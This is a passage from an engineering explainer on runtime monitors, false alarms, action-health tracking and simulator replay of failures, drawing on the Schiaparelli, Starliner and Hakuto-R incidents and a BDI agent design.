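- The measurements should fit the timeline that engineers calculated before the flight.

Schiaparelli's radar switched on 30 seconds before the lander released its parachute, so even the first check might have caught the error in time. But the lander would also have needed a way to recover, because a monitor alone would only have recorded the error before the crash. The inquiry thought Schiaparelli could still have landed if its software had used the radar to recalculate the tilt.

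Starliner's software had other cross-checks, but Dempsey and colleagues write that it had none to catch a burn time in the past, and that Boeing would add them before the next flight.

A monitor can make things worse, as Hakuto-R's filter did. The filter correctly detected that the sensor and the software's estimate disagreed, but finding out which was wrong required a third source of information. A terrain map of the route would have shown a cliff where the measured altitude jumped. On Schiaparelli, the radar echoes themselves were evidence that the lander wasn't upside down.

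Monitors can also raise false alarms. Suppose a check runs ten times a second during a six-minute descent, and sensor noise triggers it once in 10,000 checks. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% (1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰). Requiring five triggers in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if the noise is independent from one check to the next. It would delay a real alarm by only about half a second.

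Some assumptions fail gradually, as when a gripper pad wears out. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose a BDI agent that tracks the condition of each action by comparing the action's actual and expected effects as it runs. An action starts as "functional", becomes "suspect" if it is failing and "deprecated" if it fails repeatedly. The agent can retry after an isolated failure. Once an action is deprecated, a planner looks for another way to achieve the same effect. If there is none, the agent tries to learn a new description of what its actions do.

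In one example, a Mars rover takes too long or uses too much energy to drive between two points because an obstacle blocks the way. The rover looks for another route, and if the detour works but takes longer, the rover updates the expected time. The changed plan may need another safety check before the rover uses it.

The proposal gives no numerical rule for when an action becomes suspect. For the constructed arm, whose grasps normally fail 8% of the time, a team might set the limit at ten failures in a batch of 50 grasps. An arm in good condition would reach this limit in about 0.6% of batches, while an arm whose worn pad raised the failure rate to 25% would reach it in about 84%. The same counts show how often grasps fail in service, which fault injection cannot measure.

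Stringer and colleagues present a design but no experiment. The design assumes that every report the agent receives is correct, so an arm that receives "done" after a missed grasp would keep classifying the action as functional. The researchers also warn that learning from failures may be unsafe for systems such as drones, where a controlled stop would be better than an attempt to recover.

### Replaying the failure

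After a failure in service, a team can try to reproduce it in the simulator. This takes two separate tests.

In the first, the team feeds the recorded sensor data to the agent's software and checks whether it makes the same decisions. ESA's engineers did this within five weeks of the crash. When they fed the erroneous data to a simulation of the control system, it behaved as the real lander had, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). This confirmed how the software had turned a bad measurement into a crash, but it didn't show whether the simulator could produce that measurement itself.

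In the second test, the team recreates the conditions before the failure and has the simulator generate the sensor data. ESA's landing simulator had not produced the parachute motion that investigators reconstructed from the flight data. But the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's model produced rotation beyond the gyroscopes' limit, which suggested that the parachute model was the part of ESA's simulator that needed repair.

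A rare failure that depends on chance may take hundreds of runs to reappear, even in an accurate simulator. For a language-model agent, the team should record the exact model version, instructions and tool outputs, because a change in any of them can make the failure disappear.

Replaying a failure can also rule out a suspected cause. The Schiaparelli inquiry found that the software handled the direction of rotation incorrectly during saturation. Tests after the flight showed that this error made no difference, because the lander would have crashed whichever way the false rotation accumulated.

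If a failure seen in deployment doesn't reappear in the simulator, the team should repair the simulator before testing a revised agent in it. Otherwise, the revised agent may pass only because the simulator still can't produce the problem. The repaired simulator should reproduce earlier successful runs as well as the failure, since it is easy to adjust a simulator until it matches a single event.

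The recorded data becomes less useful once the agent has changed. If a revised lander keeps its parachute longer, the old radar readings no longer match its position, so the team needs the repaired simulator to generate new ones. The team should also vary the conditions, or the agent may learn to handle only the failure it has already had. After Hakuto-R, that would mean simulating cliffs of different heights at different points along the route.

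A model's errors can also spread to the next project. By the time the Schiaparelli inquiry reported in 2017, the engineers planning ESA's next Mars landing had already based their parachute model on Schiaparelli's.
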